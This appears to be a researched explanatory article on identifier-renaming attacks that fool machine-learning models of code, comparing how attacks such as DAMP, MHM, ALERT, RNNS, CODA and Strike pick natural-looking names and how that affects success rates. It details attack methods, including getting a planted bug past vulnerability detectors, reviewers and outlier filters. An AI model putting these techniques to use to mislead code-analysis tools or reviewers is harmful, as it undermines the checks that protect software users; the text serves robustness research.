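# Natural-looking names in adversarial source code: constraints, developer ratings and attack success

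## Renaming attacks and the requirement that code look natural

A renaming attack changes identifiers in a program's source code so that a machine-learning model misjudges the program, without changing how the program runs. Identifiers are the names a programmer chooses for variables, parameters and functions, unlike the fixed keywords of the language. Researchers have published such attacks since 2019, and much of the later literature concerns which replacement names an attack should be allowed to use.

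The targets are models of code, which take source text as input and return a judgement or a description of it. A vulnerability detector labels a function as flawed or clean. A clone detector labels two pieces of code as doing the same thing or not. Authorship attribution matches a file to one of a list of known programmers, and summarization describes what code does in an English sentence. The accuracy of these models varies a good deal even before an attack. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained CodeBERT, a language model for code and English, on the first three tasks. It correctly classified 96.97% of Java method pairs as clones or not, and identified the right author, out of 70, for 90.35% of Python files. It correctly classified only 63.76% of C functions from the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator Qemu as vulnerable or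 clean. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues studied attacks on summarization models that write comments for code.

### Why the program stays the same and the prediction may not

A compiler uses a variable's name only to match each use to its declaration. Renaming the declaration and every use to a name found nowhere else in the program therefore usually leaves the machine doing the same operations on the same data. But renaming can change or break a program that looks things up by name while it runs, or one that calls a function defined in another file, where the function keeps its old name. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, exclude such cases and then check that only the names in the program's syntax tree have changed. Yang and colleagues rename only local variables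 that the snippet itself declares.

The model splits code into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings are stored in a table with one row per token. For example, the row for "array" might be (0.2, 0.9) and the row for "ttypes" (−0.7, 0.1), though real rows hold hundreds of numbers. Changing a name changes which row the model looks up, so every later calculation starts from different values. Models such as CodeBERT then compute a contextual embedding for each token, which also depends on the surrounding code.

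Renaming attacks matter largely because training rewards models for using names. Programmers tend to name things for what they are, so names carry information about what code does, and a model that uses them scores better on ordinary code.

### The first attacks

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, gave an early demonstration with a short Java method that sorts an array. They attacked code2vec, a model that predicts a method's name from its body. It first predicted "sort" with 98.54% confidence, but after they renamed the variable "array" to "ttypes", it predicted "contains" with 99.97% confidence.

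Their method, DAMP, finds such names by running the usual training calculation in an unusual direction. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error, or loss. DAMP holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

v′ = v − η · ∇ᵥJ(c, y_bad)

Here v is a vector that marks the current name among all names in the model's vocabulary, J is the loss for code c when the attacker's chosen wrong answer y_bad counts as correct, and η is the step size. v′ contains a score for every name in the vocabulary. DAMP tries the top-scoring name and repeats the process if the prediction has not changed. The attacker needs access to the inner workings of the victim model (the model under attack) or of a close imitation.

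When any wrong prediction counted as a success, DAMP changed code2vec's prediction for 94% of the methods that the model had originally predicted correctly. This share is the attack success rate, and a changed program that causes an error is an adversarial example. In the same experiment, names drawn at random from the vocabulary succeeded for about 66% of methods with the same number of tries, which is perhaps the more informative result. DAMP's success rate was 42% against a different kind of model, which chooses the right variable for a blank from at most five candidates.

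Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, dropped the need for inside access. Their attack, MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), uses only the model's answers and its confidence in them. It picks one of the program's identifiers at random, picks a replacement at random from its candidate pool (the set of names an attack may use), and then decides whether to keep the change by computing

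α = (1 − new confidence in the right answer) / (1 − old confidence in the right answer)

MHM keeps the new name if α is 1 or more, and otherwise keeps it with probability α. If the model's confidence in the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.8, α is 0.2/0.1 = 2 and MHM keeps the new name. If confidence instead rises to 0.95, α is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and MHM keeps the name half the time, because accepting some names that raise confidence helps the search escape dead ends.

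Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on models that classify C and C++ programs by which of 104 programming problems they solve. It succeeded on 71.3% of programs against one model and 92.1% against another. An attack borrowed from ordinary text changed the first model's answer for 92.5% of programs, but only about one in nine of the results was still valid code. At this stage, the attack had to keep the program valid, but the new names did not have to look natural to a person. MHM gives every name in the pool an equal chance, and Zhang and colleagues note that they make no attempt to prefer similar names, such as "cnt" for "count".

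### From "buffer" to "qmp_async_cmd_handler"

Yang and colleagues objected to exactly this, and their example is a C function of one line:

```
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

A vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT correctly classified a function that reports whether a buffer, a holding area for data, is empty. When the MHM attack changed "buffer" to "qmp_async_cmd_handler" throughout, the detector misclassified the function. Yang and colleagues' own attack, ALERT, takes candidate names from a language model and keeps those closest to the old name. It changed "buffer" to "queue", and the detector misclassified that version too.

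A programmer very likely wrote "qmp_async_cmd_handler" for something that handled commands, since QMP is a control protocol of Qemu, one of the two projects behind the dataset. The name is unnatural here because the variable is a pointer to a buffer. "Queue" is not perfect either, since the type is still Buffer and the function is still called buffer_empty, but a reader could believe that a colleague chose it.

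In image recognition, an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, and a numerical limit on the shift keeps the picture looking the same. But Yefet and colleagues point out that "every change is perceptible in code", so they settled for changing a single variable and hoped that some variables matter little to readability. Yang and colleagues wanted a naturalness constraint, a rule that the changed code must look like something a programmer would write.

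### The two audiences of code

Their argument rests on the view that source code communicates with both the machine that runs it and the people who maintain it. The machine uses only the code's formal meaning, while people also rely on names, comments and familiar phrasing. *NatGen* (2022), a paper on training models to rewrite awkward code into natural code, calls these the formal and natural channels. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, illustrate the difference with two ways of adding one to a number, `i = i+1` and `i = 1+i`. The two are equivalent to a computer, but most programmers strongly prefer the first and write it that way because they expect others to read it.

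Ordinary renaming attacks preserve what a program does but may make its code much harder for people to understand. Yang and colleagues conclude that unnatural adversarial examples might not pass code review, in which other developers inspect a change before it joins the project. As evidence, they cite a finding that 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected for bad identifier names or violations of coding conventions.

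The 21.7% figure traces back to *Writing Acceptable Patches* (Tao, Han and Kim, 2014), which sorted the reasons reviewers gave in their comments for rejecting 300 patches. Its percentages are shares of all the reasons found, and one patch can contribute several. Bad naming makes up 6.3% of the reasons and violations of coding style 9.7%, for a total of 16.0%. Adding the 5.7% for missing documentation gives 21.7%, which is probably how the figure arose. Because all 300 patches had been rejected, none of these percentages gives the share of submitted patches that fail because of a name.

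The 246 developers whom Tao and colleagues surveyed rated bad naming as one of the less decisive reasons to reject a patch, well behind failed tests or new bugs, but as comparatively easy to judge. A rejected patch in these projects normally goes back to its writer for revision, so an attacker who chooses a bad name may face one more round of review and some unwelcome attention. In the study's example of bad naming, a reviewer caught a readable but misleading name, getActiveEditor, on a method that works on any editor, active or not. Reviewers clearly do look at names. The study does not show how often they would reject a name as odd as "qmp_async_cmd_handler", though the rate is presumably higher than for the everyday lapses it counted.

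### Where it matters whether a name looks natural

The review argument assumes that someone reviews the code, which depends on the attacker's goal. The literature mixes several cases worth distinguishing.

Yefet and colleagues describe a malicious developer, inside a company or contributing to an open-source project, who wants to introduce a bug and has to get it past an automatic bug detector. A person also reviews the changed code, and a bizarre name could foil the attack by drawing attention to the lines around it. Yang and colleagues have this case in mind, and here a success rate that includes attacks with bizarre names overstates the danger. However, a busy reviewer may let through names that they would not call natural if asked.

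A name that fits its surroundings has some value to an attacker even when no person reads the code, because an automated filter can remove names that stand out. This matters for malware classifiers, which may scan thousands of files that nobody opens, and for AI coding assistants, which may work through a repository with no one watching. Yefet and colleagues built a filter that finds the variable whose embedding lies farthest from the average of the other names and values in the snippet, and blanks it out if the distance passes a threshold. The filter cut DAMP's success rate against code2vec from 94% to about 26%, and the model lost only about 2% of its accuracy score on unattacked code. The test assumed that the attacker could not see the filter, which makes the filter look more effective. In *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) similarly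 require the hidden triggers that attackers plant in training data to escape inspection by both people and machines.

Some renaming studies test robustness and involve no attacker. Shen and colleagues replace identifiers with placeholders such as "var0", or with names taken from an unrelated program, and compare the results to see how a model behaves when names are no longer informative. Nobody has to be deceived, so it doesn't matter whether a reviewer would accept "var0". Such names are also common, without any malicious intent, in decompiled code, which is reconstructed from a finished program whose original names are gone.

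### What an unnatural name can still reveal

This last use is the basis for an opposing view, that unnatural adversarial examples are useful regardless of what a reviewer would think of them. If a prediction flips when only a name has changed, the prediction depended on the name, whether or not the new name looks natural.

One program in Zhang and colleagues' data tested for prime numbers and had a variable called "sushu", Chinese for "prime number" in Latin letters. When MHM renamed the variable "maxindex", the model misclassified the program. In training, "sushu" had appeared with prime-number problems so reliably that the model could recognize them by the name instead of the arithmetic. An attack limited to close synonyms might never have exposed this.

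Later studies of large language models have found similar effects. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize whole Python classes, and its score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 when they removed the meaningful names. On solutions to programming contests, where variables already have names like "a" and "n", the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Some loss is reasonable in summarization, because names are evidence of what code is for. A loss is harder to justify when the task is to predict a program's output, which names do not affect. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that renaming variables lowered the score of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, from 99.24% to about 76% on that task, although most of the other models tested lost little.

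A prediction may flip after renaming because the model relied on the old name, or because the new one is so unusual that it disrupts the computation. Yang and colleagues note that a very long name breaks into many tokens, which alone can disturb CodeBERT's output, so the failure after "buffer" became "qmp_async_cmd_handler" may not show that the model relied on the meaning of "buffer". To separate the two explanations, Shen and colleagues gave models a program and two descriptions, one correct and one belonging to another program. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time both with the original names and with placeholders, but only 76.11% of the time with names borrowed from the other program. The drop therefore came from the names' misleading meaning, not their unfamiliarity. When the researchers instead asked for a variable's type, in cases where nearby code determines it, renaming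 the variable made no significant difference. So reliance on names varies with the task, and measuring it requires controlled renaming, whether or not the new names look natural.

### Numbers that stand in for "natural"

A person can see that "queue" suits a buffer better than "qmp_async_cmd_handler" does, but an attack that tries thousands of names needs a rule it can compute to judge how well each one fits. Most such rules rely on one or more of three quantities.

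Masked-token prediction hides a token and has a language model estimate the probability p(t | surrounding code) that each token t in its vocabulary belongs in the gap. For the gap in `for (int ___ = 0;`, a model might give "i" a probability of 0.8, "j" 0.1 and "index" 0.04 (these figures are invented but plausible). The names with the highest probabilities are those that fit the surrounding code.

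Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. The result runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same direction. Using invented vectors again, if "buffer" is (3, 4) and "queue" is (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If "qmp_async_cmd_handler" were (4, −3), the products with "buffer" would cancel and the similarity would be 0. Similarity reflects how the model arranges words, which often, but not always, follows their meaning.

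Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is where it stands:

surprisal(t) = −log₂ p(t | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a token's probability adds one bit. A token with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. The score for a piece of code is the average surprisal of its tokens, so code made up of these two would score 6 bits per token. Java is 3 to 4 bits per token more predictable than English, according to earlier work that Casalnuovo and colleagues summarize, which makes it 8 to 16 times easier to guess. In their own experiment, human subjects tended to prefer the version of an expression with the lower surprisal.

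A name can have low surprisal and still be unrelated to the one it replaces. For example, "i" is common and has low surprisal in many places, but it is a poor name for a buffer.

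## How attacks restrict new names with embeddings and language models

A renaming attack first builds a pool of candidate names for each variable, then searches the pools for names that mislead the victim model. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) separate these two steps so that they can change one while holding the other fixed. Most naturalness constraints apply to the pools. If a pool contains only plausible names, the attack cannot choose an implausible one.

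Every attack also needs rules that keep the program valid. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), for example, requires that all occurrences of a name change together and that the program's syntax tree stay the same. The first rule requires care because the tokenizer may attach a neighboring character to a name, so "number" may appear as "(number" in one place and "_number" in another. For one of the models in that work, 74,194 vocabulary tokens can legally form part of an identifier. Neither rule concerns how a name looks to a reader, and the constraints described below cut such a pool to a few dozen names.

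### ALERT's candidate names, step by step

ALERT, the attack that changed "buffer" to "queue", builds its pools of candidate names with CodeBERT or with GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses the data flow between variables. Yang and colleagues explain the procedure with a variable called `index2dict`.

The model's vocabulary has no entry for the whole name, so the tokenizer splits it into the sub-tokens "index", "2" and "dict". The model then uses masked-token prediction to produce a ranked list of replacements for each sub-token. For "dict", the list might include "map" and "list". The replacements suit the surrounding code but need not resemble the original sub-tokens.

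ALERT next combines the pieces into whole names and puts each name into the code. The model computes contextual embeddings for the new sub-tokens, and ALERT joins them end to end into one long vector. It does the same for the original name, then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with "index" at (5, 0), "2" at (5, 5) and "dict" at (3, 4). The joined vectors in this table are invented, and each has a length of 10, so the cosine is the dot product divided by 100.

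| Name | Joined vector | Product with the original | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| index2dict (original) | (5, 0, 5, 5, 3, 4) | 100 | 1.00 |
| index2map | (5, 0, 5, 5, 4, 3) | 99 | 0.99 |
| key2dict | (4, 3, 5, 5, 3, 4) | 95 | 0.95 |
| array2int | (3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 0) | 80 | 0.80 |

If ALERT kept two names, it would keep `index2map` and `key2dict`. In the experiments it generates 60 candidates and keeps the top 30. The example also shows how unchanged sub-tokens prop up the score. "Index" and "2" supply 75 of the 100 points, so a name that keeps both has a high score almost regardless of its last piece. (In a real model their embeddings would shift a little too, since they depend on their neighbors.)

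A variable usually occurs several times, so ALERT repeats the procedure at each occurrence and merges the results. It then drops duplicates and strings that the language does not allow as names, such as the keyword `while` or anything that begins with a digit. It also avoids names that already occur in the code. ALERT then uses a greedy search to look for a combination of the remaining names that changes the victim model's prediction, and tries a genetic algorithm if that fails.

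ALERT keeps 30 substitute names for each variable and sets no minimum similarity, so a variable with only five good substitutes also gets 25 worse ones. Researchers fine-tuned the victim model from the same CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT that proposes and ranks the names, so ALERT judges how natural a name is with a model closely related to the one it attacks.

### Nearest neighbors among existing names

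ACCENT, the attack by Zhou and colleagues on models that write comments, picks new names from the identifiers in the whole dataset instead of generating them. It removes identifiers already in the program and keeps the five closest to the old name by cosine similarity. The vectors come from word2vec, an older method that learns by predicting the words around a given word, so words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Each word has one fixed vector, so ACCENT compares the two names without regard to the program that contains them. In sample outputs, it changed "remove" to "delete", "output" to "rawOutput" and "idx" to "idx2". It replaces single-letter names with another letter at random, without using similarity.

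RNNS, the attack in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), picks new names from a large list of real variable names. A new name must have a cosine similarity above 0.85 to the original name, and its length must differ by fewer than four characters. RNNS computes a name's vector as the average of its sub-token embeddings, using a model that it trains separately from the victim model. Of the names that meet both limits, it tries the 60 nearest to a point that starts at the original name and moves in the direction of earlier changes that lowered the victim model's confidence. RNNS always applies the limits relative to the original name, so new names stay close to it even as the point moves.

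The length limit is crude but excludes some of the worst names. RNNS would reject "qmp_async_cmd_handler" as a replacement for "buffer" because it has 21 characters and "buffer" has six, while "queue" would satisfy the limit.

In one example, a short Java program reads two integers, `a` and `b`, and counts the passes through a loop. RNNS succeeded by renaming `b` to `h`, a change few readers would object to because `b` was already uninformative. ALERT renamed `a` to `MATRIX` and `b` to `DAYS`, although `a` is a single number and nothing in the program concerns days. MHM, which has no naturalness constraint, renamed all five variables and called a plain counter `number_array`. The length limit in RNNS would have ruled out changing `a` to `MATRIX` but not `b` to `DAYS`.

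### Names borrowed from other programs

CODA, which Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) present in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, takes new names from programs in a different class. It finds the class that the victim model ranks second for the target program and samples 256 training programs from that class. It then compares them with the target, with all identifiers replaced by placeholders, and keeps the 64 most similar.

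In CODA's example, the target program sorts an array and the reference program checks whether a number is a palindrome. CODA first changes the target's structure, turning `for` loops into `while` loops like those in the reference. It then renames the array `a` to `t` and its length `n` to `len`. CodeBERT classified the original as a sorting program with 96.52% confidence, but it classifies the result as a palindrome checker with 90.88% confidence. A reader would probably accept both new names, and `len` is arguably clearer than `n`.

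CODA pairs every name in the target program with every name in the reference programs and tries the most similar pairs first. It sets no minimum similarity and continues until the model makes an error or the pairs run out. Similarity therefore affects only the order of attempts, and the programs that need the most attempts get the least similar names.

Strike, a September 2026 attack described in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), instead draws new names from programs unlike the target. It samples 256 public programs and keeps the 32 least similar, to make the renaming more damaging. From the identifiers in those 32 programs, it keeps the 30 closest to each old name. Strike renames variables and functions only if earlier edits by a language model, such as adding harmless statements or reordering independent lines, have not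 changed the prediction.

Both attacks use FastText to measure how close two names are. FastText builds a word's vector partly from short runs of letters inside the word, so names with similar spelling, such as "count" and "counter", tend to get similar vectors. Tian and colleagues call the result semantic similarity, while Duan and colleagues call the same calculation lexical similarity. Lexical similarity seems the safer label. FastText also learns from surrounding words, so a high score could reflect similar spelling or similar usage.

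Borrowing names from real code mostly rules out gibberish, but it doesn't guarantee that a name suits its new variable. That variable may have little in common with the one the name came from.

### Limits on the amount of change

Some constraints apply to the program as a whole. ACCENT changes at most two or three identifiers per program. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) allows changes to up to 40% of the tokens but requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the original and changed programs. It picks each replacement from a masked language model's top 50 predictions and accepts only tokens of the same class, so only another identifier can replace an identifier. It also allows one extra or missing operator, similar to a typing error, so the changed program may behave differently from the original.

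A cap on the number of changes limits how many odd names a reviewer could see, but not how odd each one is. Under ACCENT's cap, "qmp_async_cmd_handler" would count as one change. A similarity score for the whole program is even less sensitive to one bad name. If a program's vector were the average of 100 token vectors, replacing one token would move it by only a hundredth of the distance between the old and new tokens' vectors.

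Wen and colleagues nevertheless use similarity of this kind to rank names, favoring those that barely change the embedding of the code. They compare this with ranking by the similarity of the names themselves and with choosing names at random. Their paper's opening example renames the variable "count" to "nil", and the model then mistakes one programming-contest problem for another. "Nil" is a poor name for this variable, which holds the smallest count found so far, because the word commonly means "nothing".

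ALERT and RNNS set no cap on the number of renamed variables. Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured how much each attack changed when it succeeded. RNNS renamed the fewest variables, about 3.6 per program on average, compared with about 5.4 for MHM and about 6 for ALERT. But ALERT changed the length of each name the least, usually by only about one character, compared with two to two and a half for RNNS and three to seven for MHM.

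The attacks differ in where they get names, what they compare and when they apply the result:

| Attack | Source of new names | What the similarity score compares | How the attack uses the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | Masked-token predictions for each sub-token | Old and new name in context | Keeps the top 30 of 60 at each occurrence, before the search |
| ACCENT | Identifiers in the dataset | Two names without context | Keeps the closest five, before the search |
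| RNNS | Real variable names in the dataset | Two names without context | Requires more than 0.85, in each round of the search |
| CODA | Training programs from the second most likely class | Two names without context | Tries the closest first, with no cut-off |
| Strike | Public programs unlike the target | Two names without context | Keeps the closest 30, before the search |
| CodeAttack | Masked-token predictions | Whole program before and after | Requires at least 0.5, for each changed program |

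No standard exists for choosing among these restrictions. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers that test models with code changes meant to preserve behavior. They found that the papers define identifier renaming inconsistently, and they list measuring the naturalness and readability of the changed code as a task for future research. Two attacks may use very different pools of candidate names even if both sets of names are described as natural.

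### What the constraints let through

Similarity scores are poor at separating opposites. "Min" and "max" occur in much the same surroundings, since both hold numbers, appear in comparisons and often start out as the first element of an array. Models that learn from surroundings can therefore place them close together, and an attack may treat one as an excellent substitute for the other. Consider a loop that finds the largest element:

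```
int max = a[0];
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    if (a[i] > max) max = a[i];
```

Renaming `max` to `min` would leave the program's behavior unchanged but mislead anyone who read it. The new name suits the first line, and only the `>` in the third line shows that it is wrong. ALERT's model ranks names with the rest of the function as context, but ALERT merges the lists from all occurrences, so a name that ranks well in the first line enters the pool even if it ranks badly in the third.

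A name can also be ordinary in itself but clash with other names nearby. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, show an attack that renamed a method from "copy" to "create", which obscures the method's connection to its companion, `copyof()`.

In the same example, the attack changed "swapBlank" to "swapBlace". Attacks that replace sub-tokens separately are prone to producing such non-words. If the tokenizer splits "Blank" into "Bl" and "ank", and the model replaces "ank" with the common ending "ace", the result is "Blace". Both pieces are in the vocabulary and the whole name is a legal identifier, so a filter for keywords and invalid names would not remove it. Checking names against an English dictionary would catch "Blace", but it would also reject "idx", "buf" and many other names that programmers use. Attacks that take whole names from real code largely avoid the problem.

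Fixed-size lists can include poor names because they keep the closest candidates however distant they are. This is most obvious in Strike, which draws its names from only 32 programs, chosen for being unlike the target, and keeps the 30 closest. For a variable with an unusual purpose, even the closest name in the pool may be a poor one. A threshold like the one in RNNS can leave an attack with few names or none, which is inconvenient for the attacker but closer to the purpose of a constraint, which is to exclude unsuitable names.

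### Fitting the context and keeping the meaning

A name can fit the surrounding code without keeping the meaning of the old one. Zhou and colleagues have a neat example:

```
float avg_velocity(float distance, float time) {return distance/time;}
float density(float mass, float volume) {return mass/volume;}
```

The second function differs from the first only in its names. The new names all fit, and a programmer could easily have written the function. But a correct comment on the first function would be wrong for the second, so a model that changes its comment has made no mistake. The second function is therefore not an adversarial example for comment generation. Zhou and colleagues require similar names to exclude such cases, but word2vec may not exclude them all, because names of physical quantities probably occur in similar code.

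How much meaning an attack must preserve depends on the task. A vulnerability detector should give the same answer for both functions, because what the numbers represent does not affect whether the arithmetic is safe.

The opposite failure, a name that keeps the original meaning but looks unnatural, is milder. "idx2" keeps the meaning of "idx", but a reader may wonder where the first index is. When Mu and colleagues instruct a language model to score names, they ask separately how well each name matches its role in the program and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. Yang and colleagues asked human raters about a single statement, that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning", so a low score could reflect either failure.

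Many of the programs in these experiments have variable names with little meaning to preserve. In the three sets of short problem-solving programs that Zhang, Ma and colleagues used, the names that RNNS replaced averaged between 1.4 and 2.8 characters. Similarity to a name like `b` is almost no guide to a good replacement. Changing `b` to `h` leaves the name as uninformative as before, but changing it to `DAYS` misleads the reader about what the variable holds.

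## Attack success with and without restrictions on names

A naturalness constraint reduces the number of names an attack can try, so it should lower the attack success rate. In published averages, the loss ranges from almost nothing to about two-thirds. Much of this variation arises because the attacks being compared differ in more than the names they can use.

### Five attacks on three models

Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, ran five attacks against three models on three tasks. They used more than 150,000 target programs and over 100 million queries (requests to the victim model for a prediction). The models were CodeBERT, CodeGPT, which generates code from left to right, and PLBART, which processes the whole input before it generates anything. The tasks were clone detection, summarization and vulnerability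 detection. The vulnerability detection task used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of Java test cases for security tools.

Four of the attacks rename identifiers. MHM picks new names at random. WIR-Random does too, but it starts with the identifiers that most affect the prediction, which it finds by replacing each one in turn with an "unknown" marker. ACCENT picks the names closest to the old one by word2vec similarity, and ALERT picks names that suit the surrounding code and resemble the old name. To make the comparison fairer, Du and colleagues removed ACCENT's cap on the number of renamed identifiers and let every renaming attack choose from 30 candidates at a time. The fifth attack, StyleTransfer, changes the structure of the code rather than the names, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops or adding code that never runs.

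The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three models:

| Attack | New names | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random | 45.6 | 37.3 | 90.6 | 57.8 |
| WIR-Random | Random | 33.6 | 17.8 | 64.9 | 38.8 |
| ACCENT | Similar to the old name | 32.3 | 30.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ALERT | Similar and suited to the context | 10.1 | 8.8 | 42.2 | 20.3 |
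| StyleTransfer | None | 0.5 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 12.1 |

MHM, which uses random names, had an attack success rate of 57.83%, compared with 20.32% for ALERT. Against PLBART, however, ACCENT had a higher success rate than MHM on both clone detection and vulnerability detection.

Summarization raises all the renaming averages, and its results are the hardest to interpret. Du and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the new summary's BLEU score fell to zero. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference text, so a correct summary in different words can also score zero. The names that matter most for this task are also unusually informative. MHM succeeded against CodeBERT on 61.32% of programs when it could change only one name, chosen from the method's own name and its parameters, and on 88.81% when it could make three changes. A method's name often states what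 the method does, so a person who lost that clue might also write a different summary. Without summarization, MHM's average falls to about 41% and ALERT's to about 9%, so the gap between them widens in relative terms.

### Four measures of quality

Du and colleagues also measured how far each attack had changed the code, using four quantities.

- The identifier change rate is the number of renamed identifiers divided by the number of identifiers, with both added up over all programs: (n₁ + … + nₖ) / (m₁ + … + mₖ).
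- The token change rate is the share of all tokens that changed, counting keywords and operators as well as names.
- Average code similarity is the cosine similarity between CodeBERT's embeddings of the original and changed programs.
- Average edit distance counts the single-character edits needed to turn the old tokens into the new ones. Changing "pic" to "pics" takes one edit, and changing it to "IXSfZ" takes five.

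Higher similarity and lower values on the other three measures indicate better quality. ALERT had the best average on every measure except the token change rate, where ACCENT did better, and the two attacks with random names did worst. Du and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between effectiveness and naturalness.

The two change rates are weaker evidence for this than they look, because an attack that rarely succeeds automatically gets a low rate. In a further test on the Java part of Juliet, another collection of security test cases, ALERT succeeded against CodeBERT on only 0.14% of programs, with an identifier change rate of 0.05%, or one identifier in 2,000. Every successful attack changes at least one identifier, and hardly any function contains 2,000 of them, so the total must include programs on which the attack failed. Those programs add identifiers to the denominator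 but no changes to the numerator. Similarity and edit distance do not seem to have this problem, and ALERT and ACCENT still did better than the random attacks on both.

Du and colleagues suggest that MHM may succeed because its names produce out-of-distribution examples, which are inputs unlike the model's training data. Models are often unreliable on such inputs, but the study did not test this explanation.

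### Names and search together

The 37.5-point gap between MHM and ALERT can't be attributed to the requirement for natural names alone, because the two attacks also search differently. MHM changes names at random and keeps or rejects each change according to the model's confidence. ALERT works through the identifiers in order of importance, picks the most damaging candidate for each, and uses a genetic algorithm if that fails.

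When Yang and colleagues introduced ALERT, they removed one of its two differences from MHM by making MHM choose from the same pool of natural names. They called this version MHM-NS. Over three tasks, ALERT succeeded against CodeBERT on an average of 39.06% of programs, and MHM-NS on 24.99%. Against GraphCodeBERT, the averages were 48.79% for ALERT and 30.23% for MHM-NS. ALERT also needed about half as many queries. Its search is clearly better, and even without the genetic algorithm it reached 34.30% against CodeBERT.

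Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with a different version of MHM in each of their two tests. They report success rates only for the restricted version, but their summary is easy to misread because it drops the suffix and states that ALERT outperforms "the MHM". The original version appears only in their user study, where developers rated its names as much less natural than ALERT's. The two results together therefore don't show that ALERT beats the original MHM on both naturalness and success. Du and colleagues' figures suggest that unrestricted MHM succeeds more often than ALERT.

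Three attacks in Du and colleagues' study allow a rough comparison of naming restrictions because their search methods are nearly the same. WIR-Random, ACCENT and ALERT all replace identifiers one at a time, each with 30 candidates. Their average success rates were 38.77%, 36.40% and 20.32%, respectively. Using similar names instead of random ones lowered the average by only about two percentage points, but also requiring names to suit the context lowered it by another 16. ALERT's search is unlikely to explain this drop, since its genetic algorithm gives it an extra chance to succeed that the other two lack. The small difference between ACCENT and WIR-Random is an average of opposite effects, as ACCENT did better on vulnerability detection and much worse on summarization.

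The search method greatly affects attack success, even when the type of name stays the same. Du and colleagues propose BeamAttack as an improvement on ALERT, and both attacks take their names from CodeBERT's predictions. BeamAttack starts with identifiers in the kinds of statement that proved most sensitive, such as `for` and `if`, and develops several partly changed programs at once. On clone detection with CodeBERT, it succeeded on 22.43% of programs, compared with 14.48% for ALERT.

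A good search can more than make up for a restriction on names. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared RNNS, which limits the similarity and length of new names, with MHM and ALERT on 18 victim models. RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18. The difference was largest on clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, where RNNS succeeded on 41.28% of programs, ALERT on 10.4% and MHM on 9.58%.

### The same search with different names

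In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of an attack's search method from that of its constraints for ordinary text. They took an attack that swaps words for synonyms and kept its search method, but added a grammar check and tightened its similarity limits until human judges generally agreed that the meaning had survived. Its success rate on five datasets fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. They also found that this attack had seemed better than an older one because its constraints were looser. When both faced the same limits, the older attack's search did better.

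The closest equivalent for code is the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, which combines each of three types of name with each of seven search methods on four tasks. The first type is random strings of characters, such as "IXSfZ". The second, as in ALERT, is the 30 candidates most similar to the old name. The third is the 90 candidates that least change the embedding of the whole program. The attacked models were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, another model pre-trained on code.

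The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for three of the searches. Each cell shows the rate with random strings, then the rate when the researchers replaced them with similar names, the type ALERT uses.

| Task | Accuracy before the attack | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | MHM's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 75–83 | 50.6 → 52.1 | 63.6 → 59.7 | 50.4 → 36.8 |
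| Clone detection | 94–96 | 3.7 → 15.2 | 5.6 → 16.8 | 3.7 → 14.3 |
| Sorting programs by problem solved | 92–97 | 59.0 → 52.2 | 72.5 → 56.0 | 59.9 → 38.9 |
| Vulnerability detection | 62–64 | 69.4 → 61.2 | 71.1 → 64.7 | 68.4 → 62.0 |
| Average | | 45.7 → 45.1 | 53.2 → 49.3 | 45.6 → 38.0 |

Using the natural pool lowered attack success by an average of half a point under greedy search, four points under the genetic algorithm and almost eight under MHM's search. These averages understate the drop on most tasks, because success rose on clone detection and offset much of the drop elsewhere. On the other three tasks taken together, success fell by about 5, 9 and 14 points respectively. MHM's search probably loses most because it samples names at random, so its success depends on how many names in the pool work. Greedy search tries every candidate for a variable and needs only one that works.

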